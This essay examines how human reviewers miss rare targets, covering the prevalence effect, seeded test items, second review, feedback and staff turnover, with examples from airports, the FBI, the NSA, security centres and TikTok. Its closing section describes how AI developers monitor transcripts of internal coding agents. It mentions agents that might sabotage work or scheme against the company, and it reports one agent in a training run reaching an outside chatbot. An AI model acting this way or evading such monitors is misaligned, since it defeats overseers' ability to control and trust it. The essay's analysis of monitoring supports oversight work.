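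People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of bags, participants missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

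Professional baggage screeners also miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested new screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the design. Screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth, and rare again in the fifth. The screeners detected weapons better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may also have helped them on the fifth set, because it came last.

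People miss more targets when targets are rare, apparently mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of this research, reports that hits and false alarms generally fall together as targets become rarer. False alarms would not be expected to fall if people were getting worse at telling targets from harmless objects.

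Signal detection theory explains why a sensible person might do this. The criterion that gives the lowest total cost of errors is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

Here p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. If half the items are real and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is zero, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 gets 86% hits and 14% false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, the best criterion rises to 2.17, and the same reviewer gets only 13% hits and almost no false alarms. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss most of the real cases. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at that prevalence returns to zero. Reviewers need to know how much worse a miss is, and few will work this out from a queue that mostly shows them their false alarms.

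*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that support this explanation. In one, people had to choose the object on each screen that looked most like the target, and they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. When another team also asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back. The difficulty seems to lie largely in deciding that an object is a target. A team could therefore have reviewers rank the day's items by how suspicious they look and let someone else decide how far down the list to investigate.

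When targets are rare, people shift their criterion and also look at fewer objects before giving up. Both changes reduce hits and false alarms together, so the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart. These experiments tested visual search, and people who read logs or messages may stop early for similar reasons, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Seeded items

Many remedies for the prevalence effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the screen they have not looked at. Adding targets has worked better, and airports already do this on a large scale.

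Threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, and a screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

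Seeded items show reviewers what they missed, which ordinary work rarely does. If one item in 20 is a seeded real case, a reviewer with an 80% hit rate who handles 50 items a day will miss about one seeded case every two days. That gives a coach around ten mistakes a month to discuss. The same reviewer also misses about two cases a month among the ordinary items, and usually nobody notices.

Seeding may work mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than by teaching reviewers. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls on a series of screens, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens with a T to 250 of these ordinary screens and showed the answer after each added one, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. Further experiments suggested that the added screens helped because targets seemed more common, and that feedback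 alone did not explain the benefit. If so, reviewers may lose much of the advantage when seeding stops, even if they have seen hundreds of examples.

The students also improved mainly on the kinds of target that the researchers added. When the students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared on the added screens. A security centre that seeds only malware could make its analysts better at noticing malware but little better at noticing password theft. The researchers also added many targets. One screen in six was seeded, which raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%, so a team that seeds one item in 20 cannot assume the same benefit.

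Results on false alarms differ. Becker and colleagues found no significant increase, but the false alarm rate was only about 1%, which left little to measure. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both hits and false alarms. Airports that judge screeners only by their hit rate on projected weapons could miss a rise in false alarms, since a screener can meet the standard by stopping more bags.

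The test items also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. Some weapons appeared to pass through another object. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with a weapon projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a weapon projected into a bag.

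Screeners at this airport detected 88% of projected weapons. If they caught all of the 34% rated unrealistic, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. This estimate is rough, because the raters had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for, and a busy screener might not notice them. But screeners who do notice the flaws could learn to search for them instead of for weapons, which would raise their test scores without making passengers safer.

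Reviewers may also recognize a seeded text alert as a test because it has an impossible date, a customer name that appears nowhere else, or the same style as last week's test. An easy way to check is to ask them afterwards which items they suspected. If they guess well, the hit rate on seeded items overstates how well they catch real ones.

### Second review

In a second review, another person independently checks a reviewer's decision. This can increase or reduce misses, depending on how disagreements are resolved. The table assumes that each reviewer has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated.

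| Rule for escalation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real cases found (of 10) | Harmless items escalated (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 |
| Either reviewer says yes | 96% | 19% | 9.6 | 188 |
| Both reviewers say yes | 64% | 1% | 6.4 | 10 |

A supervisor who checks only the items that reviewers want to escalate applies the third rule. This check removes nearly all the false alarms but also some real cases, and the supervisor never sees the items that the first reviewer dismissed. Canada's outbreak-monitoring network added this kind of check when it required a vice-president to approve alerts.

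To catch misses, the second reviewer has to look at dismissed items too. This takes a lot of work, but it produces useful lessons. In 1,000 items, the second reviewer will want to escalate about 91 that the first dismissed, and one or two of these will be real misses. Investigating these disagreements will turn up a miss about once in 57 items, compared with once in 447 when rechecking dismissals at random.

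Experimental results are more mixed than the table suggests. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In the earlier experiments that included bursts of frequent targets, searching in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets. People who work side by side don't give independent opinions, and each may rely on the other to be careful.

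Seeded test cases are not clearly a better use of money than a second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image. Second review also works on real material, so nobody has to invent convincing cases. But two reviewers who share a blind spot will both dismiss the same attack, and only a case with a known outcome will reveal the mistake.

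### Comparing decisions as a group

Some teams hold sessions in which several reviewers judge the same items and then compare answers. Studies of feedback seldom test these sessions separately, so the evidence for them comes mostly from related research.

The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised a sick baby. Researchers then took them through particular incidents and identified the signs they had used. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training programme for newcomers. A review team could do the same by discussing specific cases in detail with senior staff, instead of asking them for general rules.

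Reviewers should write down their answers before discussing them, because otherwise they may all adopt the most senior person's opinion. Kahneman and Klein recommend the "premortem", which Klein developed for projects. A team imagines that its plan has failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down possible reasons. A review team could imagine that an alert it dismissed last week was a successful attack and list what it might have overlooked. This makes it acceptable to disagree with a decision that colleagues have already accepted.

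Group sessions can also reveal inconsistency. Psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a model applies the same rule every time. A team can test for inconsistency by giving reviewers the same item twice, several weeks apart. If a reviewer dismisses it once and escalates it once, one decision must be wrong, even if nobody knows which one.

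### Individual feedback helps on average, and sometimes hurts

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined the results of many earlier experiments and found that feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. They argued that feedback is less effective when it draws attention to the person and away from the task. If so, telling a reviewer "you missed the second alert from this address" should help more than publishing a ranking of who missed the most alerts.

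*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials in which health professionals were given measurements of their own work. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. The share of cases handled in the recommended way rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points when the trials were weighted by size. The median gain was 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline.

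Ivers and colleagues also looked for features of feedback that were associated with larger gains. Feedback on individual results worked better than feedback on team results, and comparing recipients with the best performers or a fixed standard worked better than making no such comparison. Feedback also had larger effects when it came with a specific plan for improvement and involved a respected local colleague whom the recipient already knew. Surprisingly, repeated feedback had smaller effects. Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Many trials also combined feedback with teaching or reminders.

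A six-point gain would matter to a review team, because raising a hit rate from 75% to 81% would remove about a quarter of the misses. But most of the medical trials concerned prescribing and test-ordering, where doctors often know the recommended practice and may need only a prompt to follow it. A reviewer who missed an attack may not know what the warning sign was, so a monthly score would be of little use unless someone also went through the case with them.

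### Who checks whom in Vienna and at the FBI

Lead analysts at the nuclear-test monitoring centre in Vienna are expected to review associate analysts' work, give them feedback and train newcomers, according to a job notice (CTBTO, 2024). Candidates need at least five years' experience with seismic or similar data. A lead analyst can look at the same recordings as the associate and find events the associate missed, which someone who checks only the finished bulletin could not easily do.

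The lead analyst must also get the reviewed bulletins out on time, and the notice sets no minimum share of work to check. When a deadline is close, checking is the easier duty to postpone. Auditors found this conflict at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

FBI linguists review intercepted calls and documents in foreign languages. They pass on what might matter and mark the rest "Not Pertinent". People who suspect a wiretap may speak in code, so a linguist who understands every word can still miss what they mean. From January 2003, FBI policy required checks on all of a new linguist's work for three months, random quarterly checks for the next nine months, and annual checks after that.

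The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined four offices for *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) and found that none had checked all the work of its new linguists during their first three months. The results for linguists with more than a year's service were also poor.

| Office | Linguists | Completed reviews | Unsatisfactory reviews |
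|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters translation centre | 32 | 5 | 0 |
| New York | 105 | 71 | 5 |
| San Francisco | 29 | 12 | 2 |
| Washington, D.C. | 92 | 63 | 10 |

Altogether, 17 of the 151 reviews were unsatisfactory, or about one in nine. More than a year of experience had therefore not made everyone's work acceptable. However, these offices had not chosen whom to review at random, and the numbers are too small to compare the offices reliably. The figures also understate missed intelligence, which would be in calls that linguists had marked "Not Pertinent". The auditors wanted the FBI to strengthen its checks on those calls.

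Supervisors supported the checks but needed the same linguists for urgent work. Checking a colleague's translation took time away from listening to new calls, and the FBI was already leaving nearly a quarter of its ongoing counterterrorism and counterintelligence intercepts unmonitored.

A year later, the follow-up audit, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), described a new policy that required random checks of "Not Pertinent" material. Specially trained reviewers would check the material, anonymously where possible, and supervisors would give prompt feedback. These changes address selective verification directly, but how much they reveal depends on how many items are checked. If 2% of a linguist's dismissals are wrong and a colleague rechecks 20 of them, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

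The new policy also cut the period of full checking from three months to 40 hours of work, followed by random checks for another 80 hours. The auditors accepted the policy as a whole, but their account includes no accuracy results that would justify 40 hours. Whether 40 hours is enough depends on which learning curve reviewers follow. After five days, the invented reviewer's error rate has fallen from 30% to about 12% on the power curve, but only to 26% on the exponential curve. A week of full checking would catch most of the early mistakes if the power curve applies, but on the exponential curve it would leave a still weak reviewer with only random checks.

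The FBI planned to assign 10 of its next 274 language analysts to quality control, so that checking would depend less on people with other urgent work. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a later Inspector General report again found problems with translation quality control.

### What coaching costs

The main expense is the time of experienced reviewers. If a coach needs ten minutes to recheck an item, the severe version of the learning curve, in which only checked items teach, gives these figures:

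| Share of items the coach checks | Coach's time per day | Working days to within two points of the plateau | Coach's total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 hours 20 minutes | 59 | 490 hours |
| Half | 4 hours 10 minutes | 118 | 490 hours |
| One in five | 1 hour 40 minutes | 296 | 490 hours |
| One in 20 | 25 minutes | about 1,180 | 490 hours |

On these assumptions, lighter coaching takes the same number of senior hours but spreads them over a longer period, during which the new reviewer makes more mistakes. The real number of hours should be smaller, because a coach can often use the evidence that the reviewer has already collected and concentrate on difficult items. The comparison still supports heavy checking at the start, as the FBI's original policy required. A team without enough senior time for this should probably hire fewer people at once. A team also takes a risk if all its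 coaching depends on one or two people who might leave.

Coaching can also pass on the coach's own mistakes. If a coach believes that fingerprint alerts never matter, trainees will learn to dismiss them and be praised for it. Agreement between coach and trainee will rise, and so will kappa, while the attacks that trigger those alerts go unnoticed. Hiding the first reviewer's name, as the FBI tried to do, reduces favouritism but doesn't correct a mistaken belief that all the reviewers share.

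Shared errors also reduce what a team gains from averaging two equally good reviewers' impressions. Their joint sensitivity is:

joint d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

The correlation r measures how far two reviewers' errors coincide. If each reviewer has a d′ of 2.12, their joint d′ is 3.0 when their errors are uncorrelated and 2.45 when r is 0.5. If they always make the same errors, the second opinion adds nothing. Coaching that makes each reviewer slightly better but also makes their errors more similar could therefore leave the team's joint decisions no better.

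Changing coaches every few months helps keep reviewers from all making the same errors, and it lets trainees see experienced people disagree. Coaches should also judge seeded items whose answers come from known outcomes, not from another coach's opinion. If several coaches miss the same item, the team has found an error that more checking by those coaches would not have corrected.

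## What turnover does to review quality

When a reviewer leaves, the replacement usually makes more mistakes at first. The team also has one fewer person to coach beginners, and it may lose the only colleague who remembered why a certain server always looks suspicious. The larger share of novices is the only one of these effects that is easy to calculate.

### The share of a team that is still learning

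Suppose a team immediately replaces everyone who leaves with a novice, and each member is equally likely to leave at any time, however long they have been there. Let λ (lambda) be the yearly leaving rate and T the number of years a novice takes to become reliable. At a rate of 0.5, a team of 20 loses ten people a year on average, and the average stay is two years.

A post has a reliable reviewer in it only if nobody has left that post during the past T years. Divide those years into n short periods. The chance that nobody leaves in any one period is 1 − λT/n, so the chance that nobody leaves in all of them is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). Everyone else is still below the standard:

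share below standard = 1 − e^(−λT)

If reviewers take two years to become reliable, 63% of the team is still below standard at an annual leaving rate of 0.5, compared with 18% at a rate of 0.1. Suppose novices recognise 60% of real cases and reliable reviewers recognise 80%. The team with higher turnover then catches about 67% of real cases, and the other team about 76%.

| Yearly leaving rate | Below standard if T is 3 months | If T is 1 year | If T is 2 years |
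|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 39% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 63% | 86% |

Only the product of λ and T matters, so halving the time to reliability helps as much as halving the leaving rate. A team that cannot pay enough to keep people may still be able to train them faster.

The assumption of a constant leaving rate is often wrong. If everyone leaves after exactly two years, as people on fixed contracts might, the yearly rate is still 0.5, but nobody stays long enough to work as a reliable reviewer. A team of ten with five departures a year has the same rate, but all five might come from the same two posts while the other eight people stay for decades. At most two members are then below standard.

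The formula also treats learning as a sudden jump. If the hit rate instead climbs steadily from 60% to 80% over the two years, the teams catch about 73% and 78% of real cases. That narrows the gap between them from nine percentage points to less than six.

Published leaving rates also need to be read carefully, because employers count departures in different ways. At an annual rate of 0.5, a team of 20 has ten departures in a year, but only about 39% of the original members have left by the end of it, because some of the ten were replacements.

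### Fewer coaches and shorter memories

With a leaving rate of 0.5 and two years to reliability, a team has about 17 novices for every ten reliable reviewers. With a rate of 0.1, it has about two. Suppose each reliable reviewer spends two hours a day rechecking novices' work, at ten minutes an item. That is enough to recheck all 50 of each novice's daily items in the low-turnover team, but only about seven in the high-turnover team.

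If novices learn only from rechecked items, which is a severe assumption, learning that takes 59 working days with full checking takes about 420 when only seven items a day are rechecked. T therefore depends partly on λ. A team that loses people quickly is likely to train replacements more slowly, so the formula understates the damage if it uses T from a more stable team.

A second review narrows the gap between the two teams. If two randomly chosen members judge each item independently and either can escalate it, the team with high turnover catches about 89% of real cases and the other about 94%. However, novices from the same course may well share errors, which would reduce the benefit.

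When a reviewer leaves, the team can lose local knowledge that even a skilled replacement lacks. An experienced analyst from another company knows what an attack looks like but not which machine runs the authorised security scans, or which customer's nightly backup resembles data theft. The Canadian outbreak network lost this kind of expertise when it phased out its technical adviser. Reviewers also remember old cases. At the supercomputing centre, the attacker's five earlier alerts were spread over a month, and a team can connect such alerts only if someone remembers them or can find them in its notes.

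Local knowledge also goes out of date, because networks and customers change. A veteran reviewer who remembers that an address belonged to a testing firm may not know that the contract ended. Good, dated case notes can therefore be more useful than memory, if someone has time to write them.

### Evidence from shops and a factory

Researchers have measured the effect of turnover on performance more directly in other kinds of work. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, studied 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. Higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and poorer customer service. The association was weaker in stores whose managers tried harder to follow prescribed standards.

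That fits the Eindhoven experiment, in which new analysts did better with a fixed sequence of checks. When experienced staff leave, a written procedure preserves some of what they know. However, bad management may both drive staff away and worsen customer service, so stores with high turnover could have poorer service even if turnover itself did little harm.

In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) had a better way to separate cause from coincidence. They studied a Chinese factory that made a mobile electronic device for a large consumer technology company. The working paper covers 44 assembly lines over 40 weeks, September 2014 to June 2015, and follows about 46 million devices for at least four years to see which needed repair or replacement. The final version appeared in *Management Science* (Moon and colleagues, 2022).

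Workers tended to wait for their monthly pay before they resigned. In the week before payday week, an average of 2.9% of a line's workers left, and in the week after it 9.3% did. Devices built in the high-turnover week were 10.2% more likely to fail later. That is a relative increase, so it would turn a failure rate of 5% into about 5.5%. (The researchers disguised the real rate to keep the company's data confidential.)

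Because the timing of payday is unrelated to the quality of components, the researchers could use it to isolate the effect of resignations. They estimated that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made failures 0.74% to 0.79% more common. They controlled for workload, order backlogs and the factory's general improvement over time, and the estimate fell only slightly when they also controlled for the defect rates of the main components.

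Payday could affect quality in other ways, for example if workers who stay are more distracted that week, so Moon and colleagues looked at the remaining weeks separately. Lines with more resignations still produced more faulty devices, but the effect was smaller, at 0.21% to 0.44% per percentage point. The researchers also took this as evidence that losing experience matters more than losing unusually able workers, though the best workers could leave first in any week of the month.

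The factory study is a poor guide to reviewers in one respect, because inspecting the devices needed no personal judgement. Workers placed every device in standard test equipment that signalled pass or fail. The researchers valued this because it meant that later failures came from assembly and not from inexperienced inspectors. The study therefore supports the idea that turnover lowers the quality of work, but it does not measure whether turnover makes people worse at spotting faults.

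The pace of turnover was also very different. About 5% of the factory's workers left in an average week, which implies a typical stay of around 20 weeks. A job that a factory can staff with such short stays must be quick to learn. Replacing someone could do much more harm in work that takes a year or two to learn.

The company watched quality closely, and its managers knew that resignations would rise after every payday, but it had not noticed that resignations were linked to device failures. The faulty devices had passed every test and broke down in customers' hands months or years later. A review team that loses experienced people may also see normal figures for a long time, since missed cases come to light late or never.

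### Burnout in security centres

Security operations centres have a reputation for wearing people out, and researchers took jobs in them to find out why. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015) base their explanation on six months of fieldwork in a corporate centre, which they checked against notes from a university centre. They describe burnout as a cause of both poor judgements and frequent departures. If that is right, review quality falls before anyone resigns, and the turnover rate measures only part of the loss.

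A later article, *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017), covers four years in five centres. An anthropologist trained five computer science students to observe the work while doing it. They expected urgent investigations but found the work boring. The first student handled malware alerts by searching through 70 gigabytes of logs a day. He dealt with at least 15 events a day, each taking about ten minutes, and was burnt out within a few weeks.

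The researchers explain burnout as a cycle. Managers don't trust analysts who have few skills, so they withhold access to user accounts and other systems. Without that access, analysts can only follow the standard procedure and pass anything difficult to a higher tier. They learn little from this, so managers still see no reason to trust them. Managers also often justify the centre's budget by counting closed cases, which discourages analysts from spending time on unusual ones.

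A novice caught in this cycle may never become reliable. If so, T would have no fixed value in the formula, and lowering the leaving rate would only keep more people at the novice level. The fieldwork describes how the cycle arises but gives no hit rates, so it cannot show how many attacks burnt-out analysts miss.

It also complicates the lesson from the retail chain. Sundaramurthy and colleagues agree that standard procedures guide newcomers and help a team coordinate. But they found that the same procedures become restrictive as analysts mature, unless analysts can question them. Procedures that protect a team against turnover could therefore also lead some experienced analysts to leave. A sensible compromise would be to require the full procedure until reviewers meet a measured standard, then let them deviate from it if they record the reason. The researchers likewise suggest that managers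 extend trust gradually.

Software can relieve some of the tedium. The researchers worked with analysts to build a program that collected the facts about each malware alert, such as the user of the infected machine, and filled in the incident form, which cut a ten-minute task to ten seconds. The program also stored local facts where a newcomer could find them. But easier software can lead a manager to treat people as interchangeable too soon. The manager asked a compliance analyst with little technical background to use the program for malware alerts, and he was uncomfortable with the work until the researchers redesigned the program.

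Most figures on analyst turnover come from industry surveys, often paid for by companies that sell products meant to reduce it. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* reports a poll of 468 analysts by Tines, which sells security automation. Nearly 65% said they were likely to change jobs within a year. If they all did so every year, their average stay would be about a year.

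Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study*, run in partnership with a software company, surveyed 160 analysts and managers. One in three was actively looking for another job, but respondents had worked in security operations for an average of five years. Many people who consider leaving presumably stay. Others move to another security centre, where they bring general skill and need to learn only the local network. The average also includes managers, who make up about a fifth of the sample.

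*Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 23% of security-centre leaders reported losing up to 19% of their staff a year, and some reported losing 40% or more. Losing 40% of the people present at the start of a year corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. In the same survey, the average time to fill a post was seven months, and 15% of organisations said it took two years or longer. The survey figures are employers' claims, and the time to fill a post doesn't include the time a newcomer then needs to learn the job.

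If the seven-month figure is roughly right, the assumption that teams fill vacancies at once is wrong. At a leaving rate of 0.5, a post is occupied for 24 months on average and then empty for seven, so about 23% of posts are vacant at any time. The proportion of novices among the people at work is unchanged, but each person has 29% more items to judge. At a rate of 0.1, about 6% of posts are vacant and each person has about 6% more items. Turnover therefore adds work for the people who stay, which could push them towards leaving too.

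Thimmaraju and colleagues argue that reducing burnout should begin with recruitment, because people whose skills don't match the job become anxious or bored. They collected 106 job advertisements from 35 organisations and found that about half asked for communication skills, while only 19% mentioned software that gathers security alerts. As they acknowledge, the idea that more accurate advertisements would reduce burnout is still a hypothesis.

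### How fast the NSA loses people

The NSA has lost staff more slowly than security centres report losing theirs. According to The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017), the agency's yearly rate had risen steadily since 2009, and a spokesman put it at a little under 6% of roughly 36,000 employees. The Virginia Gazette's *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018) reported a rate of 5.6% among staff in science, technology and mathematics, and 8% or 9% among hackers and the staff of the centre that watches for cyber attacks day and night.

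The watch centre is the closest of these groups to a team that reviews flags. At a turnover rate of 0.09, about 16% of its staff would be below standard if they took two years to become reliable, and about 24% if they took three. Both of these values of T are assumptions.

Losses in particular offices may be much worse than these averages. A former official told the newspaper that some groups had lost almost half their staff, and another former employee said people "tend to quit in packs". A senior intelligence official said that the agency was filling its vacancies but that most recruits lacked the experience of those who had left. All three spoke anonymously, but the last claim matches what the formula predicts. Simultaneous departures are worse than the formula predicts, because a group that loses half its members at once also loses the people who would have trained their replacements.

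More recent figures are harder to compare. ClearanceJobs' *NSA hiring over a thousand in the next year* (2024) reports that an agency official said in 2024 that retention efforts had lowered attrition by more than a percent. AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command and NSA Positioned To Persevere Personnel Cuts* reports that Lieutenant General William Hartman, who became acting director in 2025, said the agency loses about 7% of its workforce to retirement every year. That is more than the total rate from 2017, so either departures have risen or the two figures count different things.

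The government then ordered large cuts. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported a target of 8% of the civilian workforce, and Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) reported in December that about 2,000 people had left. Both relied on three unnamed sources. Hartman said those leaving had all volunteered and were generally old enough to retire, but Nextgov's sources said some had been dismissed.

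A single cut in staff has different effects from steady turnover. Suppose a team has 82 reliable reviewers and 18 novices, and eight of the reliable ones retire without being replaced. The share of novices rises only from 18% to just under 20%, and the average hit rate hardly changes, so auditors who checked average accuracy soon afterwards would probably find nothing wrong. But each remaining person has about 9% more work, the team has lost a tenth of its potential coaches, and the eight who left may have known more about old cases than anyone else.

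The agency may already want some of its former staff back. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* relays a 2026 Washington Post report in which a former official said the agency was asking people, especially leaders, to return. The agency was setting up five new departments at the time, so it could also have been trying to fill new management posts.

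### What moderator numbers reveal

Social media companies employ thousands of people, many of them through contractors, to judge posts that software or users have flagged. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on this work. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41% fewer (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026).

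This fall gives only the minimum number of people who left. If TikTok hired nobody during those two years, about 2,600 people left and everyone who remained had at least two years' experience. If it replaced some leavers, more people left and the team contains more novices. A team can therefore become more experienced as it shrinks, or consist mostly of beginners while its size stays constant.

The number of moderators can stay steady while the makeup of the team changes. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the number of TikTok's EU moderators rose slightly, from 6,287 to 6,354. Kroet reports that over the same period the company reduced its English, French and German moderators and added people not assigned to a language. Users who post in French depend on how many moderators can judge French posts, which the total does not show.

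The accuracy figures TikTok publicises concern its software. According to Social Media Today, the company reported that in the second half of 2025 automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. The second figure doesn't cover harmful posts that the software left up, or measure how well moderators judged the rest.

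TikTok (2025) said it removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, so each percentage point of error among them would mean 278,000 wrong removals. Automation probably changes what moderators see. If software takes the obvious cases, moderators get a harder mix, and their accuracy could fall even if nobody left or became less skilled. Comparing a team's accuracy before and after a staff cut would then confuse the effect of losing people with the effect of harder items.

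Estimating how turnover affects moderation would require a platform to publish moderators' accuracy by length of service and the number who leave each year. The share of moderators who are below standard depends on both how long they take to become reliable and how often they leave. At a leaving rate of 0.5 per year, 12% are below standard if moderators need three months to become reliable. If some kinds of post take a year to learn, 39% are below standard for those posts.

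### When a departure helps

Turnover doesn't always lower performance. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that earlier research found no consistent link between the overall amount of turnover and performance. It proposes that the effect depends on the ability of those who leave, stay and arrive, on which positions become vacant, and on whether people leave at about the same time or gradually. This theory fits the examples of the two unstable posts and the group that loses half its members at once.

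There is some evidence that moderate turnover can be useful. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compared 30 divisions of one agency over time. For tasks with many prescribed rules, performance was better with moderate turnover than with very little or a lot. Rules may help newcomers become useful quickly, and newcomers may bring energy or new ideas. But the study covers only one agency, and the best level of turnover for these tasks may be far too high for work that relies on judgement.

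The formula can also show when replacing a weak reviewer is worthwhile. At a leaving rate of 0.5, a newcomer spends on average 63% of their time on the team below standard, so their average hit rate over their whole stay is about 67%, compared with about 76% at a rate of 0.1. Replacing someone who has levelled off at 70% would therefore raise the hit rate in the stable team but lower it in the unstable one, where the newcomer would probably leave too soon to make up for the training period. This ignores coaching time and lost local knowledge, which both make replacement less worthwhile.

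Teams rarely get to choose which reviewers leave. Few teams see enough real cases to know who their weakest reviewers are, and the weakest are not necessarily the ones who resign. Cyentia found that dissatisfaction was 25% higher among experienced analysts. Good analysts also have better prospects elsewhere.

An exhausted reviewer is a different case, because they may be much less accurate than they used to be. A replacement could do better within weeks, but will tire too if the job itself is exhausting. The student who burnt out in his first few weeks at a security centre had no time to become reliable. Reducing the tedious work, or giving the reviewer a few months on something else, would keep the experience that would be lost if they resigned.

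Moving people between queues is also supposed to limit habituation, the tendency to respond less to something seen many times. The idea is plausible, and habituation may help explain why two Eindhoven analysts dismissed the Dridex alert and why the Norwegian mammogram readers' criterion rose, but neither example is a test of rotation. A newcomer might take an alert like the Dridex one more seriously but also escalate many harmless ones.

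A manager can work out in advance how much learning time rotation will require. If people change queues every eight months and need two months to learn what is normal in the new one, a quarter of the team is always learning. The previous reviewer still works in the building, though, and can answer questions. Seeded items could counter the same habit of dismissal without moving anyone, so a team might try them first and rotate people only if hit rates on those items keep falling.

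## How people review AI outputs now

AI developers use AI agents internally to write code and run experiments. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. An agent could sabotage this work, delete data or break into other systems, so a monitor reads the agents' transcripts, usually after the agents have acted, and flags suspicious ones for people to examine. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the British AI policy institute GovAI, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies its researchers knew had published information about such monitoring.

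### About 1,000 alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI described its monitor in March 2026. By then it had been running for five months and had processed tens of millions of transcripts from the company's coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that consistently schemes against the company.

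That is about 46 alerts a week. If "tens of millions" means 10 to 100 million, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts led to an alert. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same range in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences, so reviewers saw fewer than 1,000 genuine cases. Red-team transcripts could serve as seeded items if reviewers couldn't tell them from real alerts and someone recorded the reviewers' decisions.

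In September 2026, an agent in a training run found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run was stopped after another two and a half hours. Most of the delay therefore came after the review began. The reviewer may have spent some of that time understanding the transcript and some finding out who could stop the run, so response time is a poor measure of how well a reviewer judges.

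### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts at Anthropic

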